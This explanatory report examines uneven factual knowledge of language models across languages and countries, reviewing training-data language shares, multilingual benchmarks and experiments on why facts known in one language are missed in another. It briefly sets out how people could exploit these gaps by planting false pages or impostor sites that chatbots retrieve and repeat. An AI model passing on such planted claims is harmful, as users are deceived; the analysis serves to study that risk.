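# Uneven factual knowledge of language models across languages and the risk of manipulation

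## How a chatbot comes to know a fact, and how this differs by language

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them questions they used to look up in a search engine or an encyclopedia. The quality of the answers varies with the subject and the language. A model that gives accurate details about a mid-sized American city may get basic facts wrong about a Kenyan city of the same size, and the same question can get a correct answer in English and a wrong one in Hindi.

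This unevenness is a problem of quality and fairness, and it may also be one of safety. When a chatbot has little reliable text to draw on, it could give users an invented answer, an answer about the wrong person, or an answer planted by a fraudster or propagandist. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### Training and retrieval

During training, the model works through a huge collection of text, predicts each next fragment, and adjusts its parameters (billions of internal numbers) to make the correct fragment more likely next time. After enough passages that name Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia, "Riyadh" becomes the most likely continuation of a sentence about the Saudi capital. The model does not contain a list of facts, so saying that it "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that it produces the fact when asked. It generally produces a fact more reliably if thousands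 of documents repeat it than if two mention it, but it generates well-supported answers and plausible guesses by the same process of prediction.

In retrieval, the chatbot turns the user's question into a search query, a search engine returns documents, and the software gives the model those documents along with the question. The model then answers using both the documents and what it learned in training. Retrieval can supply facts that appeared after training ended, but it can also supply false claims. Users often cannot tell which parts of an answer came from a web page and which from training.

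Both routes depend on somebody having written the fact down, in some language, where a crawler or a search engine could find it.

### How much text each language has

The largest common source of training text is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. It holds over 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). It leaves out pages behind a login, including much of social media. Common Crawl counts pages by their main language, using a detector that recognises 160 languages, so it cannot count pages in any other language under that language.

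English accounts for a little over two fifths of the Common Crawl archive. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the archive's pages with its share of the world's speakers. German's share of pages is more than three times its share of speakers, while Arabic's is about a sixth. Counts of the whole web disagree. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, put it at about 20% of web pages in April. The OBDILCI figure is lower because it includes every language version of a multilingual site.

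| Language | Speakers | Common Crawl pages | Websites (August 2026) | Web pages, all language versions (April 2026) | Wikipedia articles (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 20.1% | 7.27 million |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 19.0% | 1.57 million |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% | 2.15 million |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.34 million |
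| Russian | 3.1% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 2.13 million |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% | 3.17 million |

The two counts differ almost fifteenfold for Chinese. If OBDILCI is even roughly right, the web is much less lopsided than the archive used to train the models, and part of the imbalance arises during text collection. The Common Crawl column matters most for explaining what models know.

Developers then skew the mix of languages further. Most do not publish the mix in their training data, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and ran a language detector over the results, assuming that a model's unprompted output contains languages in roughly the same proportions as its training data. English made up 92% of the output of Llama 3.1, 78% for Qwen 2.5, 75% for Gemma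 3 and 73% for Qwen 3. Russian made up nearly 10% of their Common Crawl sample but at most 1.3% of the output of any of the four models. Chinese accounted for 16% to 23% of the output of the Chinese-built Qwen models, and most other languages for almost none. They checked the method on Llama 2, whose developer did disclose its mix, and the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the disclosed one (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect). This supports the order of the languages better than the exact percentages, and the estimates come from small versions of each model. However, Llama 2's disclosed share of English, about 90%, is broadly similar to the estimates for the newer models.

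The mix of languages in the training text matters more for facts than for skills. When Takase and Honda compared models on Japanese-language tests, scores in mathematics and general exam questions rose with the total computation spent on training, whatever the language of the text. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. The fit was loose, with models from many developers in the comparison, but the pattern makes sense. A model can use arithmetic it learned in English to answer questions in Japanese, whereas it usually learns a Japanese television presenter's name from Japanese text.

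The amount of text also varies widely among languages other than English. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a large collection of non-English web text with 605 million documents in Russian and 58 million in Standard Arabic. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text available for training. Swahili, Nepali and Thai commonly fall in this group.

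Chatbots draw on Wikipedia both in training and in search. It has 348 active language editions, including Hindi with about 173,000 articles, Swahili with 140,000 and Amharic with 16,000. But article counts are a poor measure of how much useful information an edition contains. Welsh has more articles than Hindi, and Waray, a Philippine language with some 3.6 million speakers, has nearly as many as Arabic. A bot wrote most of the Waray articles, and only about 80 people actively edit that edition.

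The number of facts each Wikipedia edition states is a more telling measure. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) took 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and searched 316 editions for passages that express them. Five languages held 63.4% of the passages, while the bottom 200 together held 2.7%. Only 31.8% of the facts had a supporting passage in two or more languages. The matching software missed about a quarter of the passages it should have found, and more in small languages (36%) than in large ones (17%), so the true imbalance is somewhat milder. Coverage also varies by region, with 52% of the entries that have map coordinates located in Europe and North America and 8% in South Asia.

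Smaller Wikipedia editions contain facts that the English one lacks. *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that shows readers of English Wikipedia facts found only in the French, Russian or Chinese edition, and cites earlier work that found many such facts. For instance, Tim Cook's association with the Russia–Ukraine war appeared only in the Russian edition.

### Three gaps and one artist

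A question is usually about an entity, meaning a particular person, place, organisation, work or event. Rashed Al Shashai, a Saudi conceptual artist born in Al Baha in 1977, is well known in the Saudi art world but little known outside it. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and study) which country he comes from, as part of a test. Several models correctly answered Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed when asked in English, Hindi and Swahili.

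This is an *access gap*, in which the model can state a fact when asked in one language but not in another. The corresponding measure is cross-lingual consistency, which is how often a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages. A shortage of English text cannot fully explain this case. Hafez Gallery's *Rashed AlShashai* is a biography in Arabic and English, and the Cairo Biennale also has one in English, though nobody outside the developers knows whether either page was in the training data. Spelling may contribute. His name is normally spelled one way in Arabic, but English pages use at least four spellings, two of them in a single article, Annahar's *Inside the studio shaping Saudi Arabia’s new artistic era* (2025). That would split the little English text about him across several names. This is a conjecture, and the model may also have answered correctly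 in Arabic by guessing, since "Saudi Arabia" is a good guess when a question in Arabic concerns a man with an Arabic name.

A *coverage gap* is a fact that the model never learned because little or no training text states it. All 14 models are older than Annahar's December 2025 article about his Riyadh studio, so anything new in it is a coverage gap for them. Giving them the article would help, but asking in Arabic would not.

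A *source gap* is a lack of reliable published text on a subject in a given language, so it lies outside the model. Suppose nobody has written anything reliable about Al Shashai in Swahili. Then a model has no reliable Swahili text on him to learn from, and a chatbot that searches the web in Swahili has to use Arabic or English pages, or whatever Swahili pages it finds.

Telling the gaps apart takes more than one question. A correct answer in any language, unless it is a lucky guess, rules out a coverage gap. Wrong answers in every language suggest a coverage gap but don't prove it, because the chatbot might answer correctly if the question were worded differently.

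### What the question is about, and what language it is in

Discussions of "multilingual performance" often fail to separate the subject of a question from the query language, meaning the language in which the user asks. Official English text on Ohio's voting rules is plentiful, so if a chatbot answers a question about them correctly in English but wrongly when someone in Cleveland asks in Spanish, the query language is the cause. When a collector in London asks about Al Shashai in English, the chatbot handles the language well but has little text on the subject to draw on. A student in Mombasa who asks about him in Swahili may face both problems, and a wrong answer alone cannot show which of them caused it.

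Studies can separate the two only by holding one constant, either by asking the same question in many languages or by asking about many countries in one language. The distinction also matters in practice. Translating every question into English before answering might help the voter in Cleveland, but it would not help the collector. For Al Shashai's nationality, it would have made matters worse, since Arabic was the language in which the models got it right.

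When a model retrieves sources to answer a question, it may also show *query-language preference*, a tendency to follow sources in the language of the question over sources in other languages. This tendency matters a great deal when the sources in that language are few or bad.

### Errors, and what people do with them

A model that lacks a fact can respond "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. If it answers instead, several things can go wrong.

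| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact | A chatbot names an art school that a painter never attended |
| Substitution | An answer that puts another entity, usually a better-known one, in place of the right one | Asked about Dijon, a model describes Rio de Janeiro |
| Data void | A subject on which so little reliable text exists that whoever publishes on it dominates what people find | The only pages about a village election come from one candidate |
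| Impersonation | Someone passes as a real person, organisation or news outlet, and a chatbot repeats or recommends the impostor | A chatbot sends a bank's customer to a copy of the bank's login page |
| Manipulation | A deliberate attempt to change what people believe or do by deceiving them, here by way of a chatbot's answers | A group publishes invented reports that a polling station has closed, so that chatbots will pass them on |

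Aggarwal and colleagues asked the model Llama-3-70B in English which country Dijon is in, and it correctly answered France and named the region. Asked in Hindi, it misread the city's name as "De Janeiro", placed it in Brazil and added the year Rio was founded. The model had the fact but failed to access it in Hindi, so it substituted details about another city, and the founding year made the wrong answer sound researched.

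Mistaking Dijon for Rio is not manipulation, and neither is any other unintended error, however large, because manipulation requires a person who intends it. An error becomes relevant to manipulation when someone can exploit it. A criminal cannot use the confusion between Dijon and Rio, but if a chatbot regularly gives a small bank's customers a web address that no one owns, a criminal can buy that address.

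### The chain from missing fact to deceived user

For uneven knowledge to expose people to manipulation, four things have to happen in turn, and each calls for its own kind of study.

1. The model lacks the fact, or cannot reach it in the query language. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, measure this by country and by language. Experiments on the inner workings of open-weight models help to explain it.
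2. It answers anyway. Studies of hallucination and abstention bear on this, provided that they count refusals separately from wrong answers.
3. The error is one that somebody can exploit. The evidence comes from experiments that plant or vary the sources a model sees, from audits of chatbots on elections and news, and from tests for impostor web addresses and outlets.
4. The user believes the answer. Only studies with human participants can show this, ideally ones that record whether people check what they read.

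The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have occurred. In an invented example, if a model lacks the fact in 40% of cases, answers anyway in half of those, makes an exploitable error in 5% of the answers and convinces 60% of users, the probability of harm is 0.6%. A model with a high error rate on a benchmark can therefore pose a low risk of manipulation. The risk may still be serious, because an attacker will look for questions where exploitable errors are common instead of picking questions at random.

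Many benchmarks don't distinguish between lacking a fact and inventing an answer. If the score is the share of correct answers, "I don't know" and an invented answer both get zero, though only the invented answer can mislead anyone.

Manipulation can also work without a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that uses retrieval may have the correct fact in its parameters and still answer from a planted page that contradicts it. And when a falsehood enters the training text in quantity, for instance through state media articles, the model learns a wrong answer.

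## Benchmark tests by country and by language

Researchers have studied the first step of that chain, the missing or unreachable fact, far more than the other three. They mostly use closed-book tests, in which a model answers without documents or web search. Some tests vary the country the questions are about, others ask the same question in several languages, and one from November 2026 does both.

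### The same question about different countries

The World Bank publishes the same statistics for nearly every country, so a researcher can ask about Chad exactly what they ask about Canada. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, picked 11 of these statistics, including population, unemployment and maternal mortality. They put 2,225 questions to each of 20 models from 2023, GPT-4 among them, and scored each answer by how far off it was:

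error = |model's figure − World Bank's figure| ÷ the larger of the two figures

Errors are relative, so a model that gives 8 million for a country of 10 million people has an error of 0.2. The average error was about 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, and roughly one and a half times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. The gap between rich and poor countries was about as large as the gap between these regions. All 20 models showed these disparities, and the 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income.

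Those models are obsolete, but the design is still useful because the questions are the same for every country. Moayeri and colleagues excluded the roughly 11% of responses that yielded no usable number. A model was therefore not penalized for declining to guess about obscure countries, which matters for the later steps of the chain.

Results differ for other kinds of facts. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces XNationQA, a test covering 1,760 entities in nine countries: Japan, India, China, Russia, Germany, Spain, Mexico, the UK and the US. The entities are wars, heads of state, national parks and World Heritage sites, and each question is about a year or a region. Each question appears in four wordings and seven languages, for a total of 49,280 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-4 had the highest average score of the eight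 models in the main comparison, at 72%. It scored nearly 80% on each of the US, China and India, and models often did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain.

This is compatible with WorldBench's findings. The nine countries include none in Africa or South America, and all the entities come from lists in the English Wikipedia, so each had already been written about in English. Countries also differ in how famous their parks and wars are. WorldBench avoids this problem by using the same questions for every country.

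The choice of questions can even reverse the ranking. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, built a test called TriviaRoomQA from quizzes that people had written for human players. It has 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French, and they gave it to 30 open-weight models. Models from North American developers averaged 61% on questions about Africa and 53% on questions about Europe. But many of the African questions concern well-documented subjects such as Ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones cover French cheeses, Belgian beers and long-forgotten comedians. (None of the 30 models knew the colour of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens.)

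*ListQA* (2026) tests models on producing lists of facts. Its results follow the more familiar order, with the lowest scores for Africa and Asia. However, North America accounts for 78% of its material, so the scores for the other continents rest on much smaller samples. A single score for models' knowledge of Africa means little unless the reader has seen the questions.

### Accuracy and consistency

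Tests that vary the language need two measures. The first is accuracy in a language L:

accuracy(L) = questions answered correctly in L ÷ all questions

The second is cross-lingual consistency between two languages, L and M:

consistency(L, M) = questions with equivalent answers in L and M ÷ all questions

Two languages can have the same accuracy and still disagree on most questions. Suppose that a model answers ten questions in English and in Swahili, with these results:

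| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Swahili | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right |

Accuracy is 60% in both languages, but the answers agree only on questions 5 and 6, so consistency is 20%. An English speaker and a Swahili speaker would get different answers to eight of the ten questions, a difference that comparing the two accuracies would not reveal. Barring lucky guesses, the model has all ten facts, and every wrong answer is an access gap.

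The more accurate a model is in two languages, the less its answers can differ between them. If it answers a share p of the same questions correctly in each language, it answers at least 2p − 1 of them correctly in both, which is 20% when p is 60% and 80% when p is 90%.

Consistency in this sense also counts shared mistakes as consistent, so a model that called Al Shashai Egyptian in every language would be perfectly consistent. Tanwar and colleagues avoid this with Total Coverage, the number of facts a model gets right in every language divided by the number it gets right in at least one. In the example, that is 2 ÷ 10, again 20%.

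Aggarwal and colleagues use a Knowledge Transferability Score, which depends only on a difference between two average error rates. One is the rate for questions in the language of the country concerned, and the other is the rate for questions in other languages:

score = 2 × (1 ÷ (1 + difference) − ½)

When the two averages are equal, the score is 1, the maximum, whichever questions the model got wrong. The ten-question example would score 1 if one row represented the country's own language and the other a foreign language. The score therefore measures the gap in accuracy and does not show whether the model answers consistently across languages.

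### The same fact in different languages

The early tests used single sentences. *X-FACTR* (Jiang et al., 2020) tested models in 23 languages by having them fill in a blank in statements about entities. *Polyglot or Not?* (Schott, Furman and Bhat, 2023) tested in 20 languages whether a model assigned a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one. Both found that recall depended heavily on the language.

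XNationQA shows the same pattern for somewhat later models. GPT-4 put 97% of national parks in the right region in English, 83% in Hindi and 60% in Chinese. Its Total Coverage across the seven languages was 63% for the locations of World Heritage sites but only 28% for the birth years of leaders. Most of the open-weight models had Total Coverage below 10%.

When a model handles a language badly, a low score can reflect trouble doing the task as well as missing knowledge. Mixtral chose the right birth year for 89% of leaders in English and 9% in Hindi. Random guessing among the four options would get 25%, so ignorance alone cannot explain the Hindi score, and the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

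Studies disagree on whether it helps to ask a model in the language of the country concerned. Tanwar and colleagues found that it usually does not, and that English or another Western language did best even on questions about Asian countries. Aggarwal and colleagues found that it does help. They asked about 800 questions, such as which country Mumbai is in, in 13 languages, and tied each language to one country. Llama-3-70B, their best model, had an error rate of 2.4% when the language matched the country and 9.9% when it didn't. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 10% and 46%, and all 14 models showed a gap.

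Part of that gap is probably an artefact. Every answer is a country, so a model can use the language of the question to guess it, as may have happened with Al Shashai in Arabic. Such guesses do not help on XNationQA, because the wrong options for a park or a monument are other regions of the same country. XNationQA is therefore better evidence on this point, although its entities come from English Wikipedia lists, which favours English.

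Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for facts where the local language ought to help most. They selected Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023, had a model draft questions from them, and had people check the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. The result was 384 questions. A typical fact of this kind is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, which is common knowledge on the German web and rare elsewhere. They scored each question in each language in two ways:

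overall success = cases right in both the source language and the test language ÷ all cases

transfer = cases right in both languages ÷ cases where the model was right in the source language

Here the source language is the one that had the Wikipedia article.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
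| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |

Dividing the first score by the second gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly in the source language, which is about 64% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. So the best model of early 2025 missed about a third of the facts in the language where they were easiest to find, and failed to give about a third of the remainder in another language. The first group of failures is mostly due to facts the model hadn't learned, and the second mostly to facts it had learned but couldn't retrieve in the other language. Transfer also varied widely between pairs of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

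Larger models didn't necessarily transfer knowledge between languages better. When Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, overall success kept rising with size, but transfer improved little beyond 14 billion parameters. The largest versions recalled more facts in the source language, but the proportion they could also recall in other languages was only slightly higher.

If the shortage of text in a language matters as much as the previous section suggested, a model trained mainly on German should be less dependent on English. TriviaRoomQA allows a check, because 3,300 of its questions exist in six languages: English, French, German, Italian, Spanish and Dutch. These are the accuracies of four small models built for one European language, with a larger multilingual model for comparison:

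| Model | Built mainly for | English | French | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-8B | French | 44% | 49% | 40% | 40% |
| Lucie-7B | French | 45% | 47% | 40% | 40% |
| LLaMmlein-7B | German | 43% | 39% | 46% | 36% |
| Minerva-7B | Italian | 45% | 38% | 34% | 44% |
| Aya-32B | Many languages | 67% | 69% | 62% | 62% |

Each of the four models does about as well in its own language as in English, or better. The French results are the least convincing, because the quizzes disproportionately cover French subjects, and Aya-32B and Llama-3-70B also do better in French than in English. The results for LLaMmlein, which its developers trained from scratch on German, are more convincing because it does best in German, while most models lose several points when they switch from English to German.

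Still, 46% is a poor score when guessing would get 25%, and Aya-32B scores 16 points higher than LLaMmlein in German. Building a model for a particular language can remove the advantage of English, but in this comparison a German speaker would get more correct answers from Aya-32B, the larger multilingual model.

Mosolova and Seddah also report that, on average, models answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. The multiple-choice format inflates this figure, because a model that guessed at random in all six languages would be right at least once and wrong at least once on about 82% of questions. The result shows that answers are unstable, but it cannot establish that models know half of these facts in one language and lack them in another.

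### Commercial models in 2026

Most of the scores so far come from models that are small, old or both. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and varied the country and the language together. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and then translated them into English. The researchers asked the same questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US. Average accuracy across the eight models was as follows:

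| Subject of the question | Asked in English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| UK | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| US | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

In English, accuracy is 30 percentage points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the UK or the US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowers accuracy by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on the other two. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters much more than the query language. It does matter more, but percentage points exaggerate the difference, because accuracy on Nigeria starts at 20% in English and can fall by at most 20 points. In relative terms, switching to Yorùbá eliminates a little under half of the correct answers for all three countries, and asking about Nigeria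 instead of the UK or the US eliminates about 60%.

The researchers tested whether models knew the Nigerian figures but could not express them in a Nigerian language by asking the questions in that language and requesting answers in English. Accuracy barely changed, rising by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and less for the other languages. They infer that a model which fails in Yorùbá does not know the fact, but this is too strong, because the same models answered 20% of the questions correctly in English and only 11% in Yorùbá. For example, all eight models correctly gave the age range of the women interviewed in a national survey (15 to 49) when asked in English, but only five did so in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. The experiment rules out trouble with writing the answer, but a model may also misread the question or fail to connect it with what it learned in English.

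The averages combine very different results from individual models. On British and American facts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, with changes between −6 and +3 points, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 gave about two thirds fewer correct answers. On Nigerian facts, GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English, 31% in Igbo and 22% in Yorùbá, but with 100 questions in each language, a difference of a few points is too small to be meaningful. The strongest commercial models have thus closed much of the access gap, at least for these languages and facts. The coverage gap remains, since GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored between 66% and 79% on the UK and the US in English, but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria.

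Two open models adapted to African languages did no better. N-ATLaS, a version of Llama 3 with extra training in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, scored 15% in English and between 6% and 12% in those three languages. N-ATLaS is very small, so its scores are weak evidence of what adaptation could do for a large model.

A serious limitation of the Nigerian questions is that 81 of the 100 come from a single survey, carried out in 2024, whose final report appeared in 2025. Some models may have finished training too early to learn much from it. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did equally badly on questions about the 2006 census, but there are only three of these, too few to settle the matter. They also used Claude Opus 5 to grade the answers, including its own, and no human checked the grades.

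A larger test of Claude Opus 5, with 6,689 English questions on all 54 African countries, gives a fairer idea of what the model knows. The model scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, which covered such things as capitals, leaders and landmarks, but 26% on statistics. Overall scores by country ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco. The researchers wrote no matching questions for rich countries, so the 26% alone does not show that the model knows African statistics less well than those of rich countries. The phrase "models know little about Africa" can also be misleading, since Claude Opus 5 will very probably name Chad's capital correctly but probably not give its correct fertility rate.

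Tests like these can only cover what the question-writers thought to ask. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead asked models, in English, for everything they knew about an entity. They then compared the statements with the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, using two measures:

precision = the model's statements that the sources support ÷ all the model's statements

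recall = facts in the sources that the model's statements cover ÷ all facts in the sources

Across 500 randomly chosen entities, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 84.4% and a recall of 26.4%. The sources contradicted just under 7% of its statements and neither confirmed nor contradicted the remaining 9%. The grading was automatic and agreed with human judges on 80% of a small sample, so the figures are approximate.

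In a separate run, Giordano and Razniewski sorted the entities by popularity, using the number of statements about each in Wikidata, and sampled 200 from each group. GPT-5.4 did as follows:

| Popularity | Statements in Wikidata | Share of entities | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 20 | 62% | 75.7% | 24.2% |
| Middle | 20–49 | 33% | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| High | 50 or more | 5% | 79.2% | 38.7% |

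GPT-5.4 produced far fewer of the known facts about obscure entities than about popular ones, but what it did produce was almost as reliable. This is reassuring because a short, mostly correct answer misleads fewer people than a long invented one. DeepSeek V3.2's precision, however, fell from 63% for the most popular entities to 51% for the least popular. When Giordano and Razniewski gave models the names of 100 things that do not exist, even GPT-5.4 produced statements for 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout did so for 91.

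A model can also have low recall on facts that it has learned. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17% to 31% when the researchers set it to reason for longer, and the number of entities for which it returned nothing fell from 90 to 15 out of 500. Its parameters were the same in both runs, so at the lower setting it was leaving out facts that it could have stated.

### What closed-book scores miss

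Translation can make a question harder without anyone noticing. Tanwar and colleagues used Google Translate and GPT-4 to produce the other six language versions of XNationQA, and language experts rated a sample of the translations 4.55 out of 5 on average for grammar, fluency and coherence. Those criteria don't cover whether Hindi speakers would recognise the Hindi spelling of a Mexican national park's name. Llama-3-70B's confusion of Dijon with Rio de Janeiro in Hindi began with this kind of name. When a model fails on a rare name in an unfamiliar spelling, the result doesn't show whether it lacks the fact in that language or could not understand the question.

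Translated tests also reflect the interests of the people who wrote the originals. Tanwar and colleagues found that MKQA, a widely used multilingual test set translated from English, has questions about *Modern Family* and *Rick and Morty* but none about Bollywood shows. A model can score well on such a set in Hindi and still be able to answer few of the questions people in India would ask. NaijaFacts avoids this problem by starting from questions in the Nigerian languages, but few teams have native speakers who can write such questions.

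Reliance on Wikipedia is harder to avoid. Goldman and colleagues assume that a fact is rare in a language if that language's Wikipedia has no article on the subject, which must sometimes be wrong. They repeated their test with more popular articles and got similar transfer scores, so the assumption probably has little effect on their main result. The larger problem is that Wikipedia leaves some subjects out altogether. Even the "low popularity" entities in *Beyond Questions* have an article of at least 2,000 characters and ten or more statements in Wikidata. A rural savings cooperative or a candidate for a district council often has neither. An impostor might well choose such a target, and these benchmarks provide almost no evidence of how models answer questions about it.

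The main chatbots now search the web, but closed-book tests don't allow it. Access to outside text can make a very large difference. When Mosolova and Seddah gave two small models a search tool for the French trivia questions, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 47% to 79% and Llama-3.1-8B from 51% to 63%. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia passage in its original language, and its overall success rate rose from 34.5% to 94.3%, which shows that the model had little trouble answering in another language once it had the right text.

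That last figure is close to a best case because the researchers supplied the passage. A chatbot has to find the text itself, and where there is a source gap it may find nothing reliable. Closed-book scores understate how well a chatbot with search can answer questions that a quick search would settle, and they don't predict how well it will do when the search results are bad.

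## Experiments on why a fact known in one language is missed in another

An access gap is harder to explain than a coverage gap, where the model never read the fact at all. If a model answers a question correctly in Hindi but wrongly in Hebrew, it has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it in Hebrew. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The first is that the model does not connect the Hebrew form of a name with the entity it read about in Hindi. The second is that the model makes this connection but is less certain in Hebrew, so its answers vary more between attempts and any single answer is more likely to be wrong.

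The gap is fairly small in large recent models. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, measured it on ECLeKTic, a set of questions that Goldman and colleagues based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. GPT-5 answered 65% correctly in the source language and 59% in the other languages. DeepSeek-R1 answered 44% and 31% correctly.

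### Matching names across languages

Models appear to handle different languages partly in a shared form in their middle layers. If so, a model answers a question by converting the words into the shared form, retrieving the fact, and then putting the answer into the language of the question. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that earlier studies of models' inner workings point to failures in the first or last of these steps, and not necessarily to missing knowledge.

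Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether trouble translating names goes together with inconsistent answers across languages. They gave 12 open-weight models two tasks in 17 languages, using 2,619 facts such as that the capital of France is Paris. In one task, the model answered a question about each fact in each language. In the other, it was given three examples and translated just the names, such as "France" and "Paris", between every pair of languages. Their consistency measure was the same as Tanwar and colleagues' Total Coverage, applied to two languages at a time.

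Models answered more consistently in language pairs where they translated the names in the questions better, with correlations above 0.7 across the 136 pairs. This could be because a model that is good at Greek does well on both tasks in Greek. The results for individual facts are stronger evidence of a link, because when a model could translate neither name in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

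Such complete failures are rare, though. The largest Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, managed at least one of the translations for nearly every fact, yet it answered correctly in both languages only 64% of the time. Its average accuracy was 73%, so it was right in exactly one of the two languages in about 18% of cases and wrong in both in another 18%. Translating a name is therefore nearly always necessary for consistent answers, but far from sufficient. The names were also fairly easy to translate, since just over half of the facts concern capitals, continents and official languages, and models see the names of countries in many languages, which makes them easier than the name of a minor painter.

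Liu and colleagues then added the English name in brackets after the original one. Average accuracy rose from 73% to 76% for the largest Gemma model and from 43% to 56% for the largest OLMo model, whose training text was mainly English. Adding the Japanese name instead raised OLMo's accuracy only to 45%. An extra name helps most when it is in a form the model learned well.

### Answers that scatter

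Piratla and colleagues start from the observation that a model can give different answers to the same question. It assigns each candidate answer a score and then picks at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

probability of answer i ∝ exp(α × score of i)

The larger α is, the more probability goes to the top-scoring answer. Under the scatter explanation, the scores are the same in both languages and only α is lower in the target language. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the model picks the right one 90% of the time in Hindi, which is odds of 9 to 1. Halving α in the target language takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75%, so the right answer is still the more likely one. The alternative explanation, which statisticians call bias, is that the scores themselves differ and a wrong answer scores highest in the target language.

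Asking repeatedly can tell the two apart. Take two possible answers and a 60% chance of the right one. Three independent answers are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. If the chance of the right answer is only 40%, voting makes matters worse:

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 11 right |
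|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

If scatter causes the gap, then, combining many answers should bring the languages together. If bias causes it, combining answers should leave them apart.

One example is the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992 in Hindi but was often wrong in Hebrew. Its guesses in the other languages spread around the right year, whereas they might have fallen anywhere in history if the model had not recognised the Hebrew name. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next fragment removed the variation but gave 1986 every time. Repeated ordinary sampling was more accurate, with an average of 1991.7.

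Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ECLeKTic, they converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and compared the average for the source language with the average for the others. The difference shrank as they averaged more answers, and for about 90% of questions it became no larger than the normal difference between two correct answers in different languages. On a multiple-choice test that mixes languages within a question, the corresponding figure was about 95%. They conclude that most of the gap between languages comes from random variation in the models' answers.

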